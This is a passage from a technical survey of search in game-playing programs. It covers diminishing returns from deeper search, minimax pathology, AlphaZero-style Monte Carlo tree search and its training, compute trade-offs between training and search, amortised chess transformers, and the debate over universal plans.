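| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 61.9% | 84 |

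Deeper search does have diminishing returns in chess, at least for Fritz 6. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had thought. The growing share of draws fits the idea that decisive mistakes become rarer. However, the deeper program's losses stayed at around 11% throughout, although fewer mistakes on both sides should have reduced them too.

Measurements by speed instead of depth show a similar pattern. Heinz lists gains of 156 points per doubling of thinking time for the program TechMate in 1988 and 109 per doubling of speed for Zugzwang in 1994. For Houdini 3, a leading engine in 2013, doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 points, while doubling from two million to four million added about 80.

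Another kind of experiment counts how often a program picks a different move when it searches one ply deeper. Heinz describes a test by Hyatt and Newborn in which the program Crafty still switched moves in about 15 to 17% of positions at each step from nine to 14 plies. This seems inconsistent with shrinking gains from deeper search, unless many of the late changes are between moves of nearly equal value. Guid and Bratko later ran Crafty and two stronger programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the decline in gains depends on how good the program's evaluation function is and on whether the position is level or already favours one side, so no single curve fits all chess programs and positions.

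The limits of speed showed earlier in checkers than in chess. The program Chinook lost its 1992 match with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, by four wins to two. *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) concluded that deep search with the techniques of the time would not be enough to beat the best humans. Like the early chess work, it based its evidence on diminishing returns on too few games. Fierz (2003) calculated in a forum post, *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, that Chinook's 40-game matches were too short to be statistically significant, but repeated the experiment and thought the conclusion correct.

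### When deeper search gives worse decisions

Nau showed that in some games a deeper search makes the decision worse, an effect known as minimax pathology. Until about 1980, almost everyone had assumed that this could not happen.

The clearest case is a game Judea Pearl devised for studying search algorithms. The board is a grid filled at random with ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1, and otherwise the opponent wins.

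Nau made each square a 1 with probability 0.382, because on large boards almost any other value gives one player a nearly certain win. The player who moves last is Max, and the opponent is Min. With one move to go, Max wins if at least one of the two remaining squares is a 1, which has probability 1 − 0.618² = 0.618. One move earlier, Min chooses between two halves, so Max wins only if both are winning for Max, which has probability 0.618² = 0.382. Max's chance of winning alternates between these two values however large the board is.

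The natural evaluation function counts the ones, since more ones make a win for Max more likely. Nau calculated how often a minimax search with this evaluation picks the right move when one move wins and the other loses. For comparison, Nau simulated a second game with the same moves and evaluation but a different way of filling the board. Each branch of the tree gets +1 or −1 at random, and a final square holds a 1 if the branches leading to it add up to more than zero. Neighbouring positions share most of their branches, so they tend to be good or bad together. These are the results with 14 moves left to play.

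| Plies searched | Right move in Pearl's game | Right move in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 or 14 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a 12-ply search does no better than chance, but a 13-ply search plays perfectly. Poor evaluation near the end can't explain the 12-ply result, because with three moves left, comparing the number of ones after each move picks the correct move 95% of the time.

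Minimax can make errors more frequent because it treats estimates as facts. Suppose an evaluation labels each position won or lost for Max, and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. If Max is winning a position where Min has two moves, both moves must lead to positions that Max is winning. Minimax labels the original position correctly only if the evaluation is right about both resulting positions, which happens 81% of the time, so the error rate rises from 10% to 19%.

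Whether the next level up corrects these errors depends on the neighbouring positions. Suppose Max is to move and both moves lead to such winning positions. Minimax errs only if it has mislabelled both, so the error falls to 0.19², or 3.6%. If only one move wins, mislabelling the position it leads to is usually enough to make minimax miss the win. When the losing move leaves Min one good reply and one bad one, the error is about 17%, worse than the evaluation's original 10%. Two plies of search therefore reduce the error when neighbouring positions have similar values and increase it when the values are mixed.

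### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess positions change gradually. A player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most moves, so neighbouring positions resemble each other, as they do in Nau's second game. Nau proposed this as one reason deeper search works in chess and checkers, and other researchers had independently reached the same explanation.

Pearl doubted that the resemblance was strong enough, since one sufficiently bad move can ruin almost any chess position. Pearl instead attributed the benefit of deeper search to those bad moves. Real games are full of traps that end the game early, and a deeper search reaches more of these endings, where it can use the actual result instead of an estimate. In Pearl's game, by contrast, every line lasts equally long, and no result is certain until near the end.

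In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko tested these explanations on the chess endgame of king and rook against king. A complete table gives the number of moves to mate in every position, so they could start from a perfect evaluation and add random errors of a chosen size. They then compared the values from searches of up to 32 plies with the true ones. The endgame has both similar neighbours and many blunders, since White can easily lose the rook or give stalemate. Even so, deeper search made the values only slightly more accurate at best, and often less accurate.

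The same searches still improved White's play. With moderate errors, White needed fewer extra moves to mate as the search grew deeper, until the improvement levelled off. With very large errors, White could not mate within the 50 moves allowed.

They traced the contradiction to a bias. White picks the move with the smallest estimated distance to mate, and the smallest of several noisy estimates is usually too small. The values backed up the tree are therefore too optimistic, but by a similar amount for every move, so the moves stay in the same order. After they subtracted the bias, the errors fell sharply with depth for all but the worst evaluations. On this account, some of the earlier theory was about whether search makes a position's value more accurate, when a player only needs search to rank the moves correctly.

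A shift in the values matters when a program compares lines searched to different depths, as it does whenever it extends a check or cuts a branch short. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, found that chess evaluations also drift with depth, because they move towards the final results of the game as the search gets closer to them. Scores from eight and 12 plies are therefore not on quite the same scale, although programs routinely treat them as if they were.

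## Learned networks that guide a search

The chess programs in the last section mostly used hand-written rules to judge positions and skip branches. A neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, can learn to do both from games. The best-known design is AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win (the value).

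The policy narrows the search because the program mostly explores moves with high probabilities. If nearly all of the search goes to three moves in each position, six plies contain 729 main lines instead of the 1.8 billion in a full chess tree. The value shortens the search by serving as the evaluation function.

Earlier programs of this kind often evaluated a position with a rollout, a game played quickly from that position to the end. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined rollouts with a value network. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the rollouts and evaluated positions with the network alone.

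AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the alpha-beta program Stockfish examined 70 million. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. Silver and colleagues likened its selective search to the kind Shannon proposed in 1950. Learned evaluation has since spread to alpha-beta programs. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) note in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that most modern chess engines use a small network that they can update with little computation after each move.

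### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree through many simulations. Each simulation follows one line down from the current position and usually adds one new position at the end. For every move a from a stored position s, the program keeps three numbers: N(s,a), how many simulations have taken the move; Q(s,a), the average value those simulations returned; and P(s,a), the network's probability for the move, known as its prior. The program follows the move with the highest score

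Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula, the exploration term, favours moves with a high prior and few visits.

Suppose that c is 1, that a position has three legal moves, and that the program has run 100 simulations.

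| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.074 | 0.274 |
| B | 0.38 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.181 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The next simulation has four steps:

1. Select: the program takes B, which has the highest score. It applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, and so on down the tree, until it reaches a position it has not stored.
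2. Expand: it adds that position to the tree, with zero visits for each of its moves.
3. Evaluate: it runs the network once on the new position. The policy supplies the priors for the moves there, and the value, say 0.31 for the player choosing between A, B and C, stands in for the rest of the game.
4. Back up: it adds the value to the record of every move along the line, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. B now has 21 visits, its total value has risen from 2.00 to 2.31, and its average has risen from 0.10 to 0.11.

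Unlike minimax, Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations from all the lines it has tried, so an error in any one of them has less effect. As more visits go to the strongest replies, the average moves towards the value of best play.

When the simulations end, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. During training it sometimes picks at random instead, with probabilities proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ controls how often it departs from the most visited move.

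### How a low prior hides a good move

Suppose C is a winning sacrifice, and the network would give the position after it a value of 0.9. The program gets that value only once a simulation takes C. Until then, C's score is just 0.02 × √N(s), and the program won't try C until that score exceeds those of A and B. A's average alone is 0.20, so this takes at least 100 simulations. The scores of A and B also include exploration terms, so if their averages stay at 0.20 and 0.10, the program first tries C after about 165 simulations.

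In general, the search needs at least (Q/cP)² simulations before it tries a new move, where Q is the average value of the best move found so far and P is the prior of the untried move. Dividing the prior by ten therefore multiplies the number of simulations by about a hundred. With a prior of 0.002, the program in the example would need more than 10,000 simulations to try C even once. With the 1,600 simulations per move that AlphaGo Zero used in its first training run, the program would play A without ever trying C, the winning move.

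Untried moves start with a value of zero, so if every move the program has tried looks losing, with an average below zero, an untried move scores higher straight away and the search spreads out. The program takes longest to try a new move when it already has a decent one.

C also takes time to catch up after its first visit. If later evaluations also put its value at about 0.9, C receives almost every further simulation. But A already has about 135 visits, so C becomes the most visited move only after about 300 simulations in total.

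The early selective chess programs could miss a good move permanently. Here the exploration term keeps growing for a neglected move, so with enough simulations the program will try it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. They used puzzles with one clearly winning move, often a sacrifice, that the network gets wrong in its final output. When they ran the search with the settings used for training, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Because the network's final policy gave the correct move a low prior, solving these puzzles still took more search than with a policy read from the second-to-last layer, which gave the move a higher probability.

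### Learning to imitate the search

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with random parameters and no human games. The program plays against itself, running a search for every move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and, once the game is over, the result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large parameters.

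The squared term is smallest when the value v matches the result of the game. The sum is smallest when the policy p matches the visit shares, so the network learns to predict which moves the search will visit most. The program uses the updated network in its next games.

This works because the search usually picks better moves than the policy that guides it. In the example above, C would get about 90% of the visits after 1,600 simulations, although the network had given it a probability of only 2%. Training moves that probability towards 90%. When a similar position comes up, the program tries C almost immediately and can spend its simulations on the moves that follow. The next search is therefore stronger and gives the network a better target.

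If the search never tries C, the target for C is zero, and training pushes its prior even lower. To counter this, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise during self-play, but only to the priors of the moves at the root. The new prior is 75% the network's probability and 25% noise, and most of the noise tends to go to a few moves. If C had a prior of 0.002 and received 40% of the noise, its prior would rise to about 0.10, and the program would try it within about the first 20 simulations.

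AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. It predicted 54.3% of professional moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. The quality of the human games was fixed, whereas the search that AlphaGo Zero learned from improved along with its network.

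A network learns little from a search that only confirms the moves it already rated highest. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that shallow searches may produce many training positions of this kind. With limited computing power, a developer has to choose between many games with shallow searches and fewer games with searches deep enough to correct the network.

### Search as an approximate policy improvement

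The selection formula began as a hand-made heuristic. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a standard problem in reinforcement learning, the field that studies learning from rewards. The problem is to find the probabilities y that maximise

Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ·KL(P, y).

The sum is the average value of a move chosen with probabilities y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from the prior P, and is zero when they are equal. The best y therefore shifts probability from the prior towards moves with high values, but the KL penalty limits the shift. The weight λ equals c·√N/(k + N), where k is the number of legal moves, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. As a result, y stays near the network's prior when there are few simulations, and depends more on the values found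 by the search as the number grows.

The exact solution is y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), where the constant α makes the probabilities add up to one. Grill and colleagues proved that each simulation chooses a move whose share of the visits is no higher than its probability under this solution. The visit shares therefore follow the solution, and if the solution stays fixed, each share ends up within (k − 1)/(k + N) of the move's probability, where k is the number of moves and N is the number of simulations. With three moves and 200 simulations, that is about one percentage point.

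The exact solution changes when the search discovers something. In the example, C has about 35 visits after 200 simulations, or 18% of the total. The search has already recorded C's value of 0.9, and the exact solution gives it 91%. A program that learns from visit shares would train its network on the 18%.

Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the visit shares with the exact solution, both in training and in choosing moves. They tested the change on MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero, in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has at most 18 actions. With five simulations per move, the new version learned faster and scored much higher. With 50 simulations, it was only slightly better. Almost all the gain at five simulations came from giving the network a better target to imitate, as expected if visit shares are too coarse when there are few simulations.

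This treatment relies equally on every value Q, whether it comes from one visit or a thousand. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) derive a rule that stays closer to the prior for moves whose values are uncertain. In tree search, they estimate that uncertainty from each move's visit count. They added the rule to Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant that already computes its improved policy from values instead of visit shares. In 9×9 Go, the rule raised playing strength by an average of 107.8 Elo points over five training runs.

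The lead grew to 277 points when Oren and colleagues added an output to the network that predicts a separate value for each move. The same output weakened the original program. They had expected the new rule to benefit more, because predictions for single moves carry more information but also have larger errors, and only the new rule takes those errors into account.

### What search adds to a fixed network

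Comparing the same network with and without search separates the network's contribution to playing strength from that of the search. Silver and colleagues made this comparison with the final version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its most probable move | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
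| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of search per move | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 points, a gap so large that the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Without search, the network was still nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which ran a full search on 176 graphics processors.

More recently, Monroe and Chalmers compared two ways of choosing chess moves with the same network. The first plays the move the policy ranks highest. The second is a one-ply search, which uses the value output to evaluate the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best one. The search takes about 20 times as much computation.

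| Network | Policy only | One-ply search | Gain | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's | 1,620 | 1,853 | 233 | 61.0% → 82.1% |
| CF-240M (2024) | 2,347 | 2,385 | 38 | 93.5% → 97.6% |

One ply of search helped the stronger network much less. Monroe and Chalmers had trained it on 500 million games in which an earlier network chose its moves with a 600-node search, so its policy may already include most of the corrections a single ply would make. These figures are weak evidence of how much a deeper search would help, because it can find replies that neither of the network's outputs reflects.

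The gain also depends on how well the program uses its simulations. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's strength in chess rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's, contrary to a common belief that alpha-beta was better for chess. Oren and colleagues held the networks fixed and varied the search budget in 9×9 Go and chess. The version with their rule and the extra output was the strongest at every budget they tried, so part of its advantage comes from better search during play, not only from better training.

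### Exchanging training for search

A developer who can strengthen a program either by training its network longer or by letting it search more can trade one for the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, always with a search of 64 nodes per move. On the 9×9 board, Jones then had snapshots of the networks play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

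With ten times as much computation in training, a program could reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth as much computation in search, down to a minimum of a single node. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less computation than gaining it through training. Jones explained the result by saying that a search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that might arise.

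Which option is cheaper depends on both the rate and how much the program will be used, because a developer pays for training once and for search at every move. Let T be the original cost of training and S the cost of all the searches the program will ever run. Ten times the training costs an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it lowers the total cost only if S is more than about 9.6 times T. Extra search therefore costs less for a program that will play a few matches, but extra training may cost less for one that will answer millions of users.

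Jones also found that playing strength in this game rose regularly with compute. Before play became nearly perfect, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Other games may have quite different rates. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago and found that strength grew much more slowly with training compute than in Jones's data for small Hex boards. They did not measure how much search the extra training could replace. Outside games, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, discusses how to split a fixed budget between training a stronger model and using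 more computation on each query, for example by sampling several answers or searching over partial solutions.

### Planning while learning and planning while acting

An AlphaZero-style program uses search to produce the targets that its network imitates, to play the games that it learns from, and to choose moves once training is finished. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a version of AlphaZero that learns its own model of how a game works and searches inside that model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues switched these three uses of search on and off separately in MuZero. They tested it on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They scaled the scores so that a network with random parameters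 gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

| Where MuZero used a full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead when computing targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute the targets for learning | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both during training, but not afterwards | 90.3% |
| Both during training, and when acting afterwards | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. After training, search gave only a small boost in most tasks and mattered a great deal in just two, Acrobot (where the program must swing a jointed pendulum upright) and 9×9 Go. During training, search trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

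More search at the end of training sometimes made the player worse. With 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. Errors in the learned model could explain this, since they add up over long sequences of moves. But even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, extra simulations gained only about two points.

The value network was another source of error. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the guided search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy, performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead at every action and taking the one with the highest value was far worse than following the policy. They suggested that the values were unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes, because the network had seldom seen the results of such actions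 in training. If so, the policy both saves time and keeps the search among positions that the value network can evaluate reliably. The problem isn't universal, since the same one-step method improved both chess networks that Monroe and Chalmers tested.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations, using new mazes in a simplified Pac-Man. Search with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, especially for networks that had trained on only a few mazes, but scores still levelled off well below those of a network trained on the new kind of maze.

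In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a search's behaviour passes into the network. They added a hand-written tactical module to AlphaZero-style programs for Go and Gomoku, a game of getting five in a row. At the root of the search, the module either raised the priors of urgent moves, such as blocking a line about to win, or restricted the search to those moves. The network never received the module's output directly, so it could learn only from the resulting searches and games. They then tested the programs on positions that required a defensive move, always with 32 simulations.

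| Restricting module in training | Restricting module in the test | Correct defences, Gomoku | Correct defences, Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| On | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| On | On | 100% | 99.6% |

The scores in the last row are close to perfect because the module supplies the answers. The middle row shows that the networks kept part of the behaviour, more of it in Go than in Gomoku. They learned about as much from raised priors as from having all other moves forbidden. However, what they learned helped mainly on familiar patterns. In a further test, networks trained with the restricting module scored 17.3 percentage points higher than the others on defensive patterns like those in training, but only 1.3 points higher on patterns with a new structure.

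## Learned policies that choose without an explicit search

AlphaZero's network learns from the results of millions of searches, and after training it can also choose moves without search. The stored table for the counter game works the same way on a small scale.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge brought names for these two ways of spending computation into AI safety research, in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimisation computes an answer for the case at hand when it arises. If L(x, y) measures how bad the answer y is in case x, the procedure returns

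g(x) = argmin_y L(x, y),

the answer with the lowest loss. Amortised optimisation begins with a collection of cases x and good answers y. It finds the parameters φ that make a function f reproduce those answers with the smallest average error ℓ:

φ* = argmin_φ E[ℓ(y, f_φ(x))].

For a new case, it then computes only f_φ*(x). The word "amortised" refers to spreading the cost of training over all the later answers.

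Millidge's own formulas come from Bayesian inference, where the answer is a parameter θ of a probability distribution. The direct version minimises KL[q(θ; x), p(x, θ)] separately for each observation x, and the amortised version trains a function to predict the resulting θ. One commenter objected that this notation mixes up a model's outputs with its parameters, and suggested simpler formulas similar to the two above.

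A direct optimiser can use extra time on a hard case to examine more answers, and with unlimited computation it finds the best one. A trained function of fixed size does the same work for every case. More computation in training only brings it closer to the best possible prediction of the answers in its data, including any mistakes. Another commenter replied that developers can also spend computation on generating new data. AlphaZero does this, so its network isn't limited to a fixed set of answers.

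A direct optimiser can tackle an unfamiliar case with only the rules and a measure of success, although it may take a long time. An amortised function's performance on such a case depends on how well it generalises. Suppose a function has learned the correct moves for piles of one to 20 counters. It may compute the remainder, or it may store 20 answers and take one counter from any larger pile. Both versions fit the data perfectly and give the correct move for 21 counters, but only the remainder rule gives the correct move for 22.

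Millidge considered almost all modern machine learning to be amortised, and noted that systems that optimise directly nearly always combine the two approaches. AlphaGo's search is direct, but the networks that suggest moves and judge positions are amortised. An amortised system can also contain a direct step, as when a player scores each option with a learned function and picks the highest. "Direct" and "amortised" therefore describe parts of a system better than whole systems.

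### A chess player trained on Stockfish's answers

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of how far amortisation can go in chess, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 evaluated every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The evaluations would have taken about 8,864 days on a single processor.

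They trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. The largest took 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, while Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds to score all the legal moves. At those speeds, the network has to choose about 520 million moves before the time saved exceeds the time Stockfish spent on the training data, even without counting the time spent training the network.

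### Three predictors

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things a network could learn to predict.

To predict action values, the network takes a position s and one legal move a. It outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of win percentage, and the probability-weighted average of these ranges is the estimate Q(s, a). The player runs the network on every legal move and chooses the one with the highest Q(s, a). All three large networks worked this way.

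With state values, the network takes only a position and estimates V(s), the win percentage for the player to move. The player generates the position s′ that follows each legal move and chooses the move with the lowest V(s′), because V(s′) estimates the opponent's win percentage. Procedure (c) in the counter game works the same way but uses an exact test instead of an estimate.

With imitation, or behavioural cloning, the network learned only which move Stockfish rated best. Given a position s, it outputs a probability P(a | s) for each of 1,968 possible moves a, and the player chooses the legal move with the highest probability.

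A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a player using action values or state values needs about 30 network evaluations to choose a move, while a player using imitation needs one. Whether scoring every legal move counts as search depends on the definition.

They compared the three with 9-million-parameter networks. The ratings are relative to imitation.

| Prediction target | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
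|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Imitation | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Learning action values worked better than learning state values or imitating moves when all three used the same games, mainly because each position supplies about 30 action-value examples, one for each legal move. With equal numbers of examples, action values and state values were about equally strong. Imitation was still weaker, probably because its data left out how good the other moves were.

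### How strong the networks were

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9M transformer | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| 136M transformer | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| 270M transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

To solve a puzzle, a player had to find every move of the solution. The largest transformer solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (95.6%), but it was 412 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. It is unclear whether a larger network would close that gap.

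In blitz (fast) games on Lichess, the same transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. To explain the gap, they suggested that the two groups' ratings are poorly matched, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder per game explained most of the losses to programs.

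Another weakness came from the training data. The input left out earlier positions, so the network could not tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.

The other weakness appeared in winning positions. Stockfish's forced mates all counted as 100%, whether they took three moves or five. These scores did not favor shorter mates, so the network could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. As a workaround, when the five best moves all scored above 99%, the player used Stockfish's search to confirm this and to choose among them.

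### Networks without external search in 2026

Later networks are stronger and need much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that has one input for each of the 64 squares and a way to adapt to how the pieces move. It was trained on games that Leela played against itself with search. When it plays its most probable move, it rates 2,374 on a scale that sets the 270M transformer at 2,299, and it uses about one fifty-sixth of that transformer's computation. Scoring the position after every legal move raises its rating to 2,466.

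Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. The visit counts that the network imitates are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. The training games also come from a stronger player, so their positions differ from those the network reaches by itself. They therefore trained the *Chessformer* network further on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points, which may be slightly too high because they picked the best of many versions.

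Accuracy falls as the winning line gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original network on forced mates and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate.

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles give the network more chances to make a mistake, which explains only part of the decline. If the position after a correct first move is as hard as an average puzzle one move shorter, the network finds that first move in about 94% of mates in three, 83% of mates in four and 75% of mates in five.

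They also avoid the label "grandmaster" for such networks. The label is based on online blitz games and matches between programs, and nobody has tested these networks in long games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the only other result, a 5–0 match win over a player rated above 2,100.

Programs that search are still much stronger than those that don't. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, one network rates 1,658 by its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a separate scale for full engines. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) also describes programs with deep search as far stronger than any model without it. Badanin's network, which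 learned from 1.07 billion human games, rates 1,837 against a weakened Stockfish, but it is designed to follow a requested style of play rather than to win.

### A stored answer for every position

A table listing the right move for every position would need no generalisation, but chess has far too many positions for such a table. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^64, or about 2 × 10^71, arrangements. Most of these are impossible in a real game, and Shannon estimated the number of positions at about 10^43.

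Storing one of 1,968 moves takes 11 bits, so a table with 10^43 entries would need about 1.4 × 10^43 bytes. That is roughly 2 × 10^29 times the size of the public tables for eight-piece endgames. At a billion entries a second, filling the table would take about 3 × 10^26 years. These estimates are slightly too low, because the table would also have to record castling rights and any earlier positions that could lead to a draw by repetition.

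### The dispute over universal planning

Robotics researchers argued about a similar table in the 1980s. A conventional planner produces a sequence of actions from a known starting point, and the sequence fails if something unexpected happens. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a single plan that specifies a reaction for every anticipated situation, including sabotage. The robot would check its situation after each step and look up what to do next.

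In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, which rules out the action "think about it". Ginsberg argued that such plans would usually be too large to store. A robot with *n* on/off sensors and *a* on/off switches for its actions can face 2^*n* situations, so it has (2^*a*)^(2^*n*) possible plans.

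Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could store a plan. With g gates (the basic units of a circuit), there are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits, because each gate can be one of 16 types and each connection has g + n possible sources. A circuit can represent only one plan, so if there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. For a robot with one switch, the two numbers become equal at about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors, 20 million with 30 sensors and 15 billion with 40. The size of the circuit needed for a typical plan therefore grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

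Ginsberg thought chess was an especially poor candidate for a compact plan, because moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move. Ginsberg accepted approximate plans for tasks such as video games, where speed matters. But an agent with a fixed plan can't improve its choice by thinking longer, and Ginsberg suggested that the ability to do so separates cognitive from noncognitive behaviour. Ginsberg did not object to preparing for all reasonably likely situations, as long as the agent could replan when something else happened.

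Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would also imply that vision is impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images are not arbitrary, and Chapman expected the same to be true of most practical tasks. An agent can also remember a little about what it is doing, whereas Ginsberg's universal plan depends only on the current sensor readings.

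Ginsberg had used the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a version with 45 blocks and about 10^56 arrangements. Its decision-making circuit has only 152 gates. Blockhead copies an existing stack by keeping a few markers on the scene:

1. It marks the bottom block of the stack to copy.
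2. It finds another block with the same letter.
3. If anything is on top of that block, it moves those blocks to the table one at a time.
4. It adds the block to the new stack and moves the first marker up by one.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the first marker reaches empty space.

The circuit never represents the whole arrangement of blocks, and most differences between arrangements don't affect the next step. But the 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds the blocks and keeps track of the markers. Chapman's program also read the block positions directly from the simulation instead of from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that another solution relied on sensors designed for the fruitcake problem. Chapman's visual operations were more general, so the complaint applies less to them, but much of the solution still depends on them.

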